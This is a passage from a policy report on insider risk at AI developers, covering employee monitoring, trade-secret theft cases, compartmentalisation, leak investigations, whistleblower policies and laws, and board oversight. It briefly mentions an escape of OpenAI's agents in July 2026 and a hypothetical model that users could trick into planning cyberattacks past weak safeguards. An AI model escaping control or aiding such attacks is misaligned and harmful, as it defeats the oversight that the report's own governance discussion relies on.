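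The experiment also varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether they received the cash they were promised. Among monitored participants, those who felt fairly treated cheated less. This is useful evidence for procedural justice, but cheating on a short task for a stranger is very different from risking prison to steal a company's most valuable file.

Monitoring deters some people. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a field experiment with 768 employees of an American telemarketing company, who earned bonuses for the donations they raised. Managers normally phoned some donors to confirm their pledges and deducted false ones from the bonuses. During the study, the company made it look as if it was catching fewer false pledges than it did. A significant share of employees responded by cheating more. Many others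 did not, and whether employees cheated more was related to how well they thought the company treated them.

The two experiments are compatible if surveillance restrains people who would otherwise cheat and antagonises some who would not. *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) offers suggestive evidence for the second effect, since workers threatened with monitoring seemed to feel less trusted. Thiel and colleagues accept that targeted checks can work when they catch a specific offence and bring an immediate response, as with theft by restaurant staff. An alarm triggered by copying model weights is this kind of check, while software that records an engineer's keystrokes all day is more like the surveillance in their experiment.

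### When trust makes theft easier

Martin and Mercer describe insider risk as the risk that comes from trusting people, because staff have access to valuable things and learn how the organisation's security works. At a young company whose employees all seem to share a mission, managers may see little reason to restrict who can open which files. Colleagues lend each other passwords and hold doors open. These habits can last long after the company has grown too large for everyone to know each other.

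Commitment is also easy to fake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a capable state may train people before they apply for sensitive jobs. Someone who has trained for months to join a safety-minded developer will know what to say about safety at the interview. Genuine warmth towards colleagues is not much better evidence of loyalty. Klaus Fuchs had friends at Los Alamos while he was spying for the Soviet Union. Moore and colleagues were surprised that insiders could stay on fairly good terms with their co-workers while betraying their organisation and country.

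Personnel security cannot reliably distinguish such people from loyal ones. According to Martin and Mercer, many of its practices have only limited evidence behind them. A developer therefore needs controls that work even when it has misjudged someone.

### Linwei Ding and Xuechen Li

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres in 2022. He pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted it to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs to a personal account, which helped him avoid Google's security systems. While still at Google, he became involved with one Chinese technology company and founded another. Prosecutors said that in December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he was there when he was in China. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of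 seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

Ding wanted to run his own company, and nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests that he thought Google's aims were improper or its managers unfair. He took the files while he still worked at Google, when better controls might have stopped him, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite his 2025 indictment as an example of the risk from former employees. The badge incident also shows how a favour between colleagues can defeat a security measure, whether or not the colleague knew what Ding was doing.

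The case against Xuechen Li is less settled. In August 2025 xAI sued Li, one of its early engineers, accusing him of copying secrets about its chatbot Grok before a planned move to OpenAI. He had recently sold about $7 million of xAI shares. The following month a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, but the order did not decide whether he had stolen anything. xAI also sued OpenAI, and a judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to refile.

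If xAI's allegations are true, Li could have acted out of ambition or for money, without any moral objection to his employer. He may also have had a low opinion of xAI, which could have made taking the files easier to justify. Neither Li's case nor Ding's shows that legitimacy is irrelevant to theft, but a company whose staff fully approved of it would still need to guard against people like Ding.

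### Fewer people or more loyal people?

A simple calculation can compare the benefits of limiting access and improving trust. Suppose that each person with access to a secret has the same small chance, p, of trying to steal it, and that they decide independently. If n people have access, then:

Chance of at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses invented values for p. Even the lowest is at least fifty times the rate that Taylor and Snow estimated for treason, although stealing trade secrets is probably more common than treason.

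| People with access | p = 1 in 2,000 (more trust) | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 500 (less trust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 78% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose a developer with 3,000 employees starts in the middle column. If it makes its employees half as likely to try to steal the weights, the chance that someone tries falls from 95% to 78%. If it instead cuts access from 3,000 people to 50, the chance falls to 5%. Even if resentment of the restrictions makes those 50 people twice as likely to try, the chance is only 10%.

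The same resentment would increase the risk to research methods much more. If 1,000 researchers need to know a technique to do their jobs, the company can't reduce that number to 50. Doubling their willingness to steal would raise the chance of an attempt from 63% to 86%, while halving it would lower the chance to 39%. Harsh controls on the weights could therefore make other secrets less safe if they anger the wider staff.

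No study has shown that better treatment halves theft at an AI company, or that compartmentalisation doubles it. The calculation also treats every attempt alike, although weights are much harder to steal than ideas. Limiting access would still have the advantage if theft were less common. When attempts are rare, the risk is roughly proportional to the number of people with access, so cutting that number to a sixtieth cuts the risk to about a sixtieth.

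### Compartments at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security after accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying its models. Employees working on some secret projects could discuss them in shared offices only with colleagues cleared for the same project. OpenAI also kept some of its technology on offline computers and used fingerprint scanners to control access to certain rooms.

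Compartmentalisation limits how much any one person can steal, so it is one of the few measures that work against a spy whom nobody suspects, unless the spy is in the most important compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it the central principle for protecting research methods. At their second level, it is only an informal practice. By the third, companies use code names and separate confidentiality agreements for each compartment. At the fifth, staff in the most sensitive compartments may not work in any other, and some might have to live on site.

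Higher levels of security hamper research at an AI company, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. The workshop's experts mostly agreed that strict measures were necessary against the strongest attackers but harmed productivity and culture. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the harm.

Secrecy can also reduce employees' trust. In an open company, a researcher who worries about a project can ask the people working on it. Once the company restricts access to the project, she has to take her leaders' word that it is safe. If she already doubts them, secrecy will probably make her more suspicious, even when its real purpose is to keep out foreign spies.

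### Hunting for leakers

OpenAI's security team reportedly looks for leakers by giving a news article to a special version of ChatGPT. The tool suggests which internal documents or messages the information came from and who could have seen them. This could narrow a search quickly, but it can also cast suspicion on many innocent people.

Suppose that 300 employees could open a leaked document and one of them gave it to a reporter. Suppose also that the tool has a 90% chance of flagging the leaker and a 5% chance of flagging each of the others. On average it will flag about 15 innocent people, and the chance that any one person it flags is the leaker is:

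0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 299 × 0.05) ≈ 6%

If only 20 people had access, the figure would rise to 49%, because there would be far fewer innocent people to flag. Compartments can therefore make leak investigations fairer as well as easier. But even then, the company would be wrong about half the time if it assumed everyone the tool flagged was guilty.

A search that begins with a news article can only find people whose information reached the press, so it would not have caught Ding, whose files never appeared in a newspaper. A system that can search every team's messages is also a new target and would need especially tight protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access may reveal compartmentalised information to people who should not see it.

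Such searches also harm employees who have leaked nothing. Someone who knows that the security team can search her messages may stop writing down her doubts about a model's safety, and her managers will then be less likely to learn of them. Asking staff to unlock their personal phones, as OpenAI reportedly did before the dismissals of October 2026, intrudes further on their privacy.

A company can also look for the source of a leak without reading messages. At their fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest giving people slightly different versions of a secret document, such as a training recipe, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the person who received it. But the company has to deceive its own researchers, who might waste time and computing power on an altered recipe and would have reason to doubt the next document they received.

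### Controls that staff might accept

No published study has asked employees of AI developers which security measures they consider fair. Drawing on research in other workplaces, Thiel and colleagues recommend giving staff a say in when surveillance is appropriate, telling them what data the company collects and letting them see their own. They cite a survey in which simply explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70%. Acceptance in a survey does not guarantee better behaviour, but explaining the monitoring takes little effort.

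Thiel told Cowboy State Daily (*Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires*, 2022) that some employees see monitoring as fair because it catches wrongdoers, but that most people in his research had reacted badly to it, especially when employers used it to punish. AI developers may have more employees who see monitoring as fair than most companies do, since many of their staff believe that stolen weights could cause a catastrophe.

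Those employees will probably object least to controls that protect the weights without accusing anyone, such as requiring two people to approve access or using software that prevents copying. Both can apply to executives as well as junior engineers, and neither involves reading private messages. They also protect honest employees from suspicion if something goes missing. Measures that examine people's lives are harder to justify. They include tracking travel, reviewing social media posts and requiring staff to disclose personal relationships, all of which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list at their fourth level. A company facing a hostile intelligence service may need some of them, but it would have a better case for imposing them on the fifty people who can reach the weights than on everyone.

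How a company treats people who report security problems also matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for such whistleblowers at their second level, alongside basic measures such as disk encryption. Aschenbrenner says he had no such protection at OpenAI.

Companies could use anonymous surveys to find out which controls their staff resent. In their reporting guide, Delaney and colleagues treat motive as one of three factors in insider risk, and ask developers to tell regulators about background checks, security violations and the number of people they have flagged as concerning. They do not ask developers to report whether employees think the company treats them fairly, so a regulator could receive a complete report without learning that half the staff had stopped trusting the security team.

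## Which laws, reporting channels and governance structures affect both trust and security?

Employees have less reason to take a concern to a journalist if they can tell somebody who has the power to act and won't punish them for speaking. A company can set up an internal reporting channel, legislators can protect people who go to a regulator, and a board or an outside evaluator can check managers' decisions. By December 2026 several AI developers had such arrangements, but few gave employees good reason to believe anyone could overrule the chief executive.

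### Company reporting channels

OpenAI first published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after the scandal over its exit agreements, and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer one. Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing the risks of its models. By late January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs. The table compares OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) with Anthropic's policy as described in AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

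| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else working for the company | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators |
| What they can report | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern about AI safety | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anonymity | A hotline through which the company can reply without learning who wrote | A hotline that uses software from an outside supplier |
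| Who handles a safety report | The compliance team, which may pass it to senior leaders or the board's safety committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
| Retaliation | Forbidden, with dismissal as a possible penalty | Forbidden, with a promise of internal and external reviews of compliance |

At OpenAI, a report of fraud or harassment can lead to an investigation, but when an employee reports a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision and had enough information. A tester who thinks a launch is dangerous could therefore learn that the right executives considered her objection, even though no one independent judged whether they were right. OpenAI also asks staff to consider whether a decision followed sound reasoning and real debate, because "disagreement alone does not mean something has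 gone wrong". This is close to Tyler's argument that people accept unwelcome decisions if the procedure was fair, but for employees to accept a decision on those grounds, they have to believe the debate was real.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy gives an employee no stated right of appeal, and she cannot insist that the safety committee hear her. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company but criticised this omission. AIWI also doubted whether an employee could enforce the promise not to retaliate, since American employment contracts usually let a company dismiss people at will.

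When Anthropic's policy came out, reports went to Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. A founder can act quickly on a report, but he is also part of the management that an employee may distrust. For less formal complaints, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency response system and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. One employee, asked online how the anonymous line worked, said they would in practice just post in a suitable Slack channel. Employees who feel able to do that probably don't need the anonymous line much.

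Internal channels have a security advantage because a report to the board or the compliance team gives nothing to competitors. Both already have a duty to keep the company's secrets. Running these channels requires little beyond the time of the people who answer reports, although some reports will be mistaken or malicious.

It is less certain that internal reporting channels prevent leaks. In a 2020 study of hotline records from American public companies, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that firms with more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits later and to pay less in settlements. This suggests that frequent internal reporting can be a good sign. But companies that encourage reporting may also be better managed in other ways, and the study did not measure leaks.

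### Why employees may avoid them

AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that would worry a careful employee. About 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, but people who first reported internally made up 95% of the documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same group of people, those who began internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation:

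(95% ÷ 75%) ÷ (5% ÷ 25%) ≈ 6.3

The figures come from different groups, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a company can't punish a whistleblower it doesn't know about. Even so, the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises people to be very cautious about internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers.

The US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. An employee who reports a fraud only to her managers therefore lacks this protection, which gives her a reason to report outside the company.

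AIWI, a whistleblower charity, surveyed employees of leading AI companies in 2025. Some of the results appear in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch. Most respondents did not know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy, and about half doubted they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious concern. None was confident that regulators would understand such a concern and act on it. People who answer a whistleblower charity's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published new policies since the survey.

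The survey also contains some direct evidence that bad channels encourage leaks. One employee, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective way to deal with an urgent danger, but would have preferred "more direct and structured channels". Another expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" instead of dismissal. A written ban on retaliation does little to stop a manager from quietly leaving someone out of meetings, though OpenAI's definition of retaliation does include deliberately isolating people.

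How companies react to outside scrutiny may also affect whether staff trust these policies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* described drastic differences between companies, with some supporting legal protection and others having a reputation for cracking down on dissenters. The Information reported that when AIWI asked developers to publish their policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

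### California and the European Union

California's SB 53 protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law. For other reports, it protects only certain safety staff, and only when they report a catastrophic danger. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards.

SB 53 probably builds more trust through its rules on internal reporting channels. Besides the quarterly updates to the board, developers must give an anonymous reporter monthly updates and remind employees of their rights every year, according to AIWI. They also need a separate channel for complaints about senior leaders. These duties address one of the most common reasons employees report outside the company, which is the suspicion that nobody has read their report. OpenAI's published policy does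 not commit the company to all of these duties, although the company may carry them out anyway.

EU law protects more people. OpenAI's appendix for EU countries covers former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders, as the EU's whistleblower directive requires. The directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, from August 2026. The European AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an anonymous online reporting tool in November 2025.

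European law can protect a disclosure to the press. An employee may qualify if she reported to the company or a regulator and nobody took appropriate action in time. She may also qualify if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to a regulator would expose her to retaliation or let evidence disappear. The first condition resembles the most controversial demand in the Right to Warn letter. This condition gives a company a strong reason to answer complaints on time, because ignoring one may entitle the employee to go to a newspaper. However, an employee who sincerely misjudges the danger may make secrets public.

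### A danger that breaks no law

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company whose testers find that users could trick a new model into planning cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars of damage. Under pressure from rivals, the company releases the model with safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around.

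In Bullock and Arnold's version, the company also misrepresents its test results, which might be illegal. Suppose instead that the company tells no lies and follows its published safety framework, which has no rule about attacks of this size. An engineer reports the results confidentially to a government agency, and the company fires her. The table shows how each law would probably apply.

| Law | Would it protect her? | Reason |
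|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Probably not | It covers reports of violations of law |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | The expected damage is far below $1 billion, unless more than fifty people could die or suffer serious injury |
| New York's whistleblower law, if she worked there | Possibly | It also covers serious and specific risks to public health or safety |
| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act | No | It covers only government employees |
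| Federal securities laws | Probably not | The company has not misled its investors |
| EU law, if she worked there | Possibly | Weak safeguards might breach the AI Act's duty to reduce serious risks |
| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably | It covers substantial and specific dangers to public safety |

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows that such cases are realistic. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had noticed the risk beforehand and told a government body.

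An employee with concerns about her company can stay silent, risk her job by going to an official, or leak anonymously and hope not to be identified. A law that makes going to an official safer should therefore draw some people away from leaking to the press. No study has measured whether that happens at AI companies.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would bar companies from punishing current or former employees and independent contractors for reporting a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or people inside the company with the authority to act.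 The bill does not cover disclosures to journalists.

The bill would also protect people who report weak security, because its definition of a security vulnerability includes any lapse that could let someone steal the most advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies would be an example, provided the directors who received it had authority to address the problem. Protecting such reports would help a company keep its secrets safe, although many people see whistleblower protection as a threat to them.

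A whistleblower who suffered retaliation could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. She would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if it had not decided within 180 days. This time limit matters because federal investigations can be slow. Wilson and colleagues recount that one prompted by John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing, took nearly four years.

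Double back pay might not cover what an employee loses at an AI company, where shares can be worth far more than salary. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 a year and loses $3 million in unvested shares. If she wins her case after a year without work, she would receive $800,000 in double back pay. A court might also compensate her for the shares, but Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the law on unvested shares is unsettled. They also note that the bill doesn't mention threats to an employee's visa, which could silence many foreign researchers.

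Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They fear that whistleblowers would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, so a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. The bill reduces this problem by protecting an employee who reasonably believes the company failed to respond properly. But she would have to make that judgement with weaker legal support than her employer and without knowing how a court would interpret the phrase.

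The Information reported that AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold accept that a very broad law might let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor. They think this bill avoids the problem because it protects only reports made to the government or within the company. It also protects only lawful acts, so an engineer who illegally copied model weights could not excuse the theft by sending a complaint to Congress. The remaining risk is that an official leaks what a whistleblower reports, or that a foreign government hacks the agency that stores it.

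The bill had not become law by early December 2026. On 3 August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them a better chance of reaching a vote. If Congress passes neither version before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

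Congress could also have weakened protection by overriding state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described such a plan in June. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious federal proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Employees would then have an outside authority that could stop a release, which no whistleblower law can do by itself.

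### Boards that can overrule the chief executive

An employee who takes a concern to the board relies on the board being able to overrule management. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make this more likely and to keep the company to its public mission. It holds special shares that let it elect directors. Anthropic also needs approval from both the board and the Trust before it goes ahead with a model on the grounds that the model adds little to existing risks.

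The Trust can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The trustees may have been satisfied with the reports or preferred to raise questions privately. Employees outside those discussions cannot tell whether the Trust is satisfied or weak. If the Trust published even one decision with its reasons, staff would have some basis for judging it, whether or not the decision favored management.

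OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but a staff revolt led to his reinstatement within days. A board's power over management therefore depends partly on whether employees regard the board as legitimate. Directors who want to stop a dangerous release will need to persuade the employees working on it.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. These formal powers are considerable, but an employee deciding whether to rely on them would also look at what happened to people who went to the board. Aschenbrenner says his security memo contributed to his dismissal. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and tested GPT-4 as an outsider, says OpenAI removed him from the testing programme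 after he took his concerns to the board. Both accounts concern earlier boards and come from one side of a dispute. OpenAI could reassure staff by letting them appeal directly to the committee and reporting how many did.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Outside evaluators cannot overrule management, but they can tell the board, the government or the public what they find. If evaluators get the employee-like access that Altman and Dario Amodei endorsed in September 2026, and can see test results and talk freely to researchers, a worried employee has less need to leak information. She may also trust management more when outsiders confirm its claims.

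Each additional person with access could steal or leak information. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting theft, adding ten evaluators to the fifty employees who can reach the model weights raises the chance of at least one attempt from about 5% to about 6%. In practice the increase would be smaller, since evaluators can usually test a model without being able to copy it. Their access to research methods and internal messages is harder to control.

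Evaluators who discover wrongdoing are also poorly protected. Many work for independent organisations that have agreements with a developer but are not its contractors in the usual sense. Gitau and colleagues argue that the federal bill would leave them out, and suggest covering anyone who receives access to a private AI system under a written agreement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended legal safe harbours for evaluators and clear protection for whistleblowers. Even with legal protection, a developer could still punish an evaluator by choosing a different one next time.

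At the end of September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, an agreement between AI developers and the Trump administration. One of its four commitments was to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which means employees have no legal way to enforce them. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House later gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

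Koch and his co-authors object that a voluntary system lets a company share what it wants and hide the rest. They note that OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it, and that outside investigators found at least one other incident before OpenAI made it public. Altman admitted that the company had been slower than it would have liked. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer could still be useful, as financial auditors are, but staff would have more reason to trust one whom management could not dismiss for an unwelcome finding. Because the accord requires little of companies, it gives employees little evidence of good faith until the first audits appear.

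### Researchers' bargaining power

So far, leading researchers have probably changed company policy more often than any trust or committee has. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for scarce talent had given top researchers great influence over their employers. Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of these researchers had criticised. Employees said they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California.

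OpenAI said its positions depended on how fast its technology was advancing. Curi's sources also mentioned political pressure, and companies that expect regulation anyway have good reason to help write it. Researchers may therefore be taking credit for decisions that executives would have made without them. The cancelled donation is the clearest sign of the researchers' influence, because it is a specific decision and some researchers had openly criticised the group.

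Bargaining power has a security advantage because a researcher who can change a policy by threatening to resign doesn't need to leak secret documents. But the threat also reminds management that the same researcher could take years of knowledge to a competitor.

Nobody elected these researchers or the executives, so the common objection that the researchers are unelected is a better argument for giving legislators and regulators the final decision than for leaving it to management. The objection does have some force, since a few very well-paid scientists may have different interests from the public, and they can veto sensible agreements as well as reckless ones. Officials in Washington complained to Curi that AI companies keep changing their minds about regulation, and a source close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

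Some employees also have more of this power than others. A famous scientist can criticise the company on X, while a contractor who labels training data would be easy to replace. Even prominent researchers may lose their influence if AI takes over more of their work. According to The Next Web, Claude already writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its products. A company that needs fewer researchers will have less reason to fear losing them, so employees who want lasting protection should try to get it written into contracts and laws while they are still hard to replace.

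### Clear rules and fair investigations

Two easier reforms need neither a new law nor a new board. The first is to tell employees exactly what they may share with outsiders. OpenAI's policy lets employees report to regulators and legislators without asking permission, but it lists only government bodies as outside authorities and classes unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Employees who work with a private evaluator for their job have to look elsewhere to learn the limits of authorised cooperation, and uncertainty about those limits was central to the October 2026 dismissals.

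A better rule would list the kinds of information that evaluators may receive, name someone who can approve anything else, and set a deadline for their answer. For example, an engineer might be free to discuss how a model behaved in a test, but need approval to share details of its design. If the approver refused, the engineer could ask the safety committee to reconsider. This would prevent some accidental leaks, and honest employees would no longer have to guess which conversations could get them fired. The rule would also slightly help a spy, who would learn which conversations attract no attention.

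The second reform is to investigate suspected leaks fairly. The company would tell the accused employee in writing what they had allegedly done, let them respond, have someone outside the security team and the employee's management chain decide the case, and allow an appeal. OpenAI's policy commits the company to a process that is fair to both the complainant and the accused, but does not set out these steps. Tyler's research suggests that colleagues would more readily accept a dismissal after such a process, even if they liked the person dismissed.

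Security teams sometimes have good reason to withhold evidence that could reveal how they detect spies or which secrets they are protecting. In those cases, the company could show the evidence to an independent lawyer with the necessary clearance, who would report whether it supported the accusation against the employee. This would delay a dismissal by days or weeks, but the company could suspend the employee's access in the meantime.

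## Can a lack of leaks be a bad sign?

Good reporting channels and fair investigations would probably reduce leaks, but so would frightening employees or keeping them ignorant. A developer that has gone two years without a leak may have earned its employees' silence or bought it, and outsiders would see the same thing in both cases. The argument against treating silence as a success has four steps:

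1. Outsiders cannot see most of what happens inside an AI company.
2. Employees are therefore sometimes the only people who can warn them of a danger.
3. Employees who trust the company more than it deserves will not give the warning, and many who are afraid or have a lot of money at stake will not either.
4. A company can therefore look secure because it deceives its staff, frightens them or pays them to keep quiet.

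A lack of leaks can be a bad sign, but how often it is depends on how much outsiders need employees and on what keeps employees quiet.

### How much outsiders depend on employees

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe an information gap between the people who carry out a developer's safety framework and almost everyone else, including the company's own directors, senior managers and employees on other projects, as well as regulators and customers. A tester may know about a worrying result that the chief executive hasn't heard about.

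Van Loo (2026), in *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, calls the private employee arguably the most important regulatory agent guarding against problems such as consumer exploitation and disinformation. His examples include the employees who exposed Theranos, whose unreliable blood tests endangered patients, and Wells Fargo, which opened millions of fake accounts in its customers' names.

Famous scandals may exaggerate how often employees blow the whistle. *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud* (Morris, 2017) describes a study of 663 firms that faced litigation over false financial reports. Whistleblowers had targeted only about 10% of them. But employees are probably a more important source of warnings at AI developers, because few outsiders see how an unreleased model behaved in a test, whereas auditors and investors routinely examine company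 accounts.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fits this pattern. Hugging Face could announce the break-in because it was the victim, but it could not have known about the earlier warnings inside OpenAI.

Homewood and colleagues propose that independent reviewers check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. This would narrow the gap, and employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not mentioned to senior management. But a thorough reviewer would still have to interview staff, and some would hold back.

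### Why employees hold back

According to Homewood et al., some employees censor themselves because they fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, and others because they expect nothing to change. Some want to keep a high salary or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. The company may also prefer not to hear bad news, because if a review shows that managers knew of a danger and did nothing, a court could later treat this as evidence of negligence.

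An employee who trusts the company too much sees nothing to report, like the tester who assumes her leaders have already considered the danger in the memo. She is not censoring herself, so an anonymous hotline or a whistleblower law would not lead her to speak up.

It is plausible that undeserved trust keeps employees silent, but there is much less evidence for this than for the silencing effect of fear. The survey of US federal employees seems to count against it, since those who thought their agency was fair were slightly more likely to report wrongdoing. However, the comparison included only employees who had recognised something as wrongdoing, so it would have missed anyone who trusted the agency too much to notice a problem.

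### Shares as a collective reward

Homewood and colleagues also warn of a "code of silence" when everyone gains from the same result. They cite *Incentives for dishonesty* (Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues, 2017), an experiment with 95 internal auditors recruited at two conferences in Germany. The auditors had three minutes to find ten wrong sums in a list of thirty, and then each marked another participant's sheet. For 50 of the auditors, pay depended on these marks.

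When pay depended on individual scores, 14% of the 50 auditors misreported their partner's score, and the average reported score was still accurate. When partners shared their earnings equally, 30% misreported, and the average reported score was 16% too high. Eleven auditors gave their partner a perfect score, which only two people had achieved. Balafoutas and colleagues replicated the results with students in the version published in 2020.

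The experiment shows that shared pay can tempt a minority of people to exaggerate a score in their team's favour, even when honest reporting is their profession. Homewood and colleagues take it to show that employees may act dishonestly as a group, but the auditors acted separately, did not know who their partners were, and mostly told the truth. The experiment also tested exaggerating a score, which is different from keeping quiet about a danger.

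At an AI developer, equity can be this kind of shared pay, because a successful release raises the value of everyone's shares and a scandal lowers it. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees with $2 million in shares each, and a disclosure reduces the share price by 5%. The employee responsible loses $100,000, while her colleagues together lose about $500 million. She might willingly give up $100,000 to clear her conscience but hesitate to take the same amount from each of her colleagues. They also have a financial reason to discourage her from disclosing anything.

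Unvested shares can discourage an employee from leaking, because she may lose all of them if the company dismisses her. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, but he had been there only a few months. Shares that have vested and can be sold may have the opposite effect, because a rich employee can afford to lose her job.

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016), the study that Morris describes, looked for this effect in real companies. It found that firms gave ordinary employees more stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) while they were misreporting their finances, an increase of 14% compared with firms that nobody had accused. Among the misreporting firms, those that avoided whistleblowers had granted 78% more options than those that insiders exposed.

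The study covered only firms that faced litigation, so it leaves out any that avoided it by keeping their staff quiet. A published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, argues that the evidence is "largely circumstantial" and that other explanations are possible. For example, fast-growing firms may both grant more options and face more pressure to exaggerate their results. AI developers also have an innocent reason to grant shares generously, because their rivals do. Large grants are therefore not evidence of wrongdoing, but they make an employee's silence less reassuring.

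### When only a few people know

Some proposals for international agreements on AI would rely on employees to reveal violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines six ways for states to check that others are following rules on large-scale AI development. Three use security features in AI chips or devices attached to them, and the other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues warn that the effectiveness of these programmes "depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices".

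A company can reduce the number through compartmentalisation. Suppose that a developer is secretly breaking an agreement, and that each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one of them reports it is:

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

If only 20 people know, the chance of at least one report falls to 33%. If managers also chose those 20 for their loyalty, and each has only a 0.2% chance of reporting, it falls to about 4%. The true figure could be even lower, because members of a small team tend to reassure one another.

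Limiting access to protect the model weights from theft may also remove most of the potential witnesses to wrongdoing. A developer can avoid much of this problem by restricting the weights more tightly than information about how it trains, tests and uses the model. An employee who knows that a model failed a safety test can report it without being able to copy the model.

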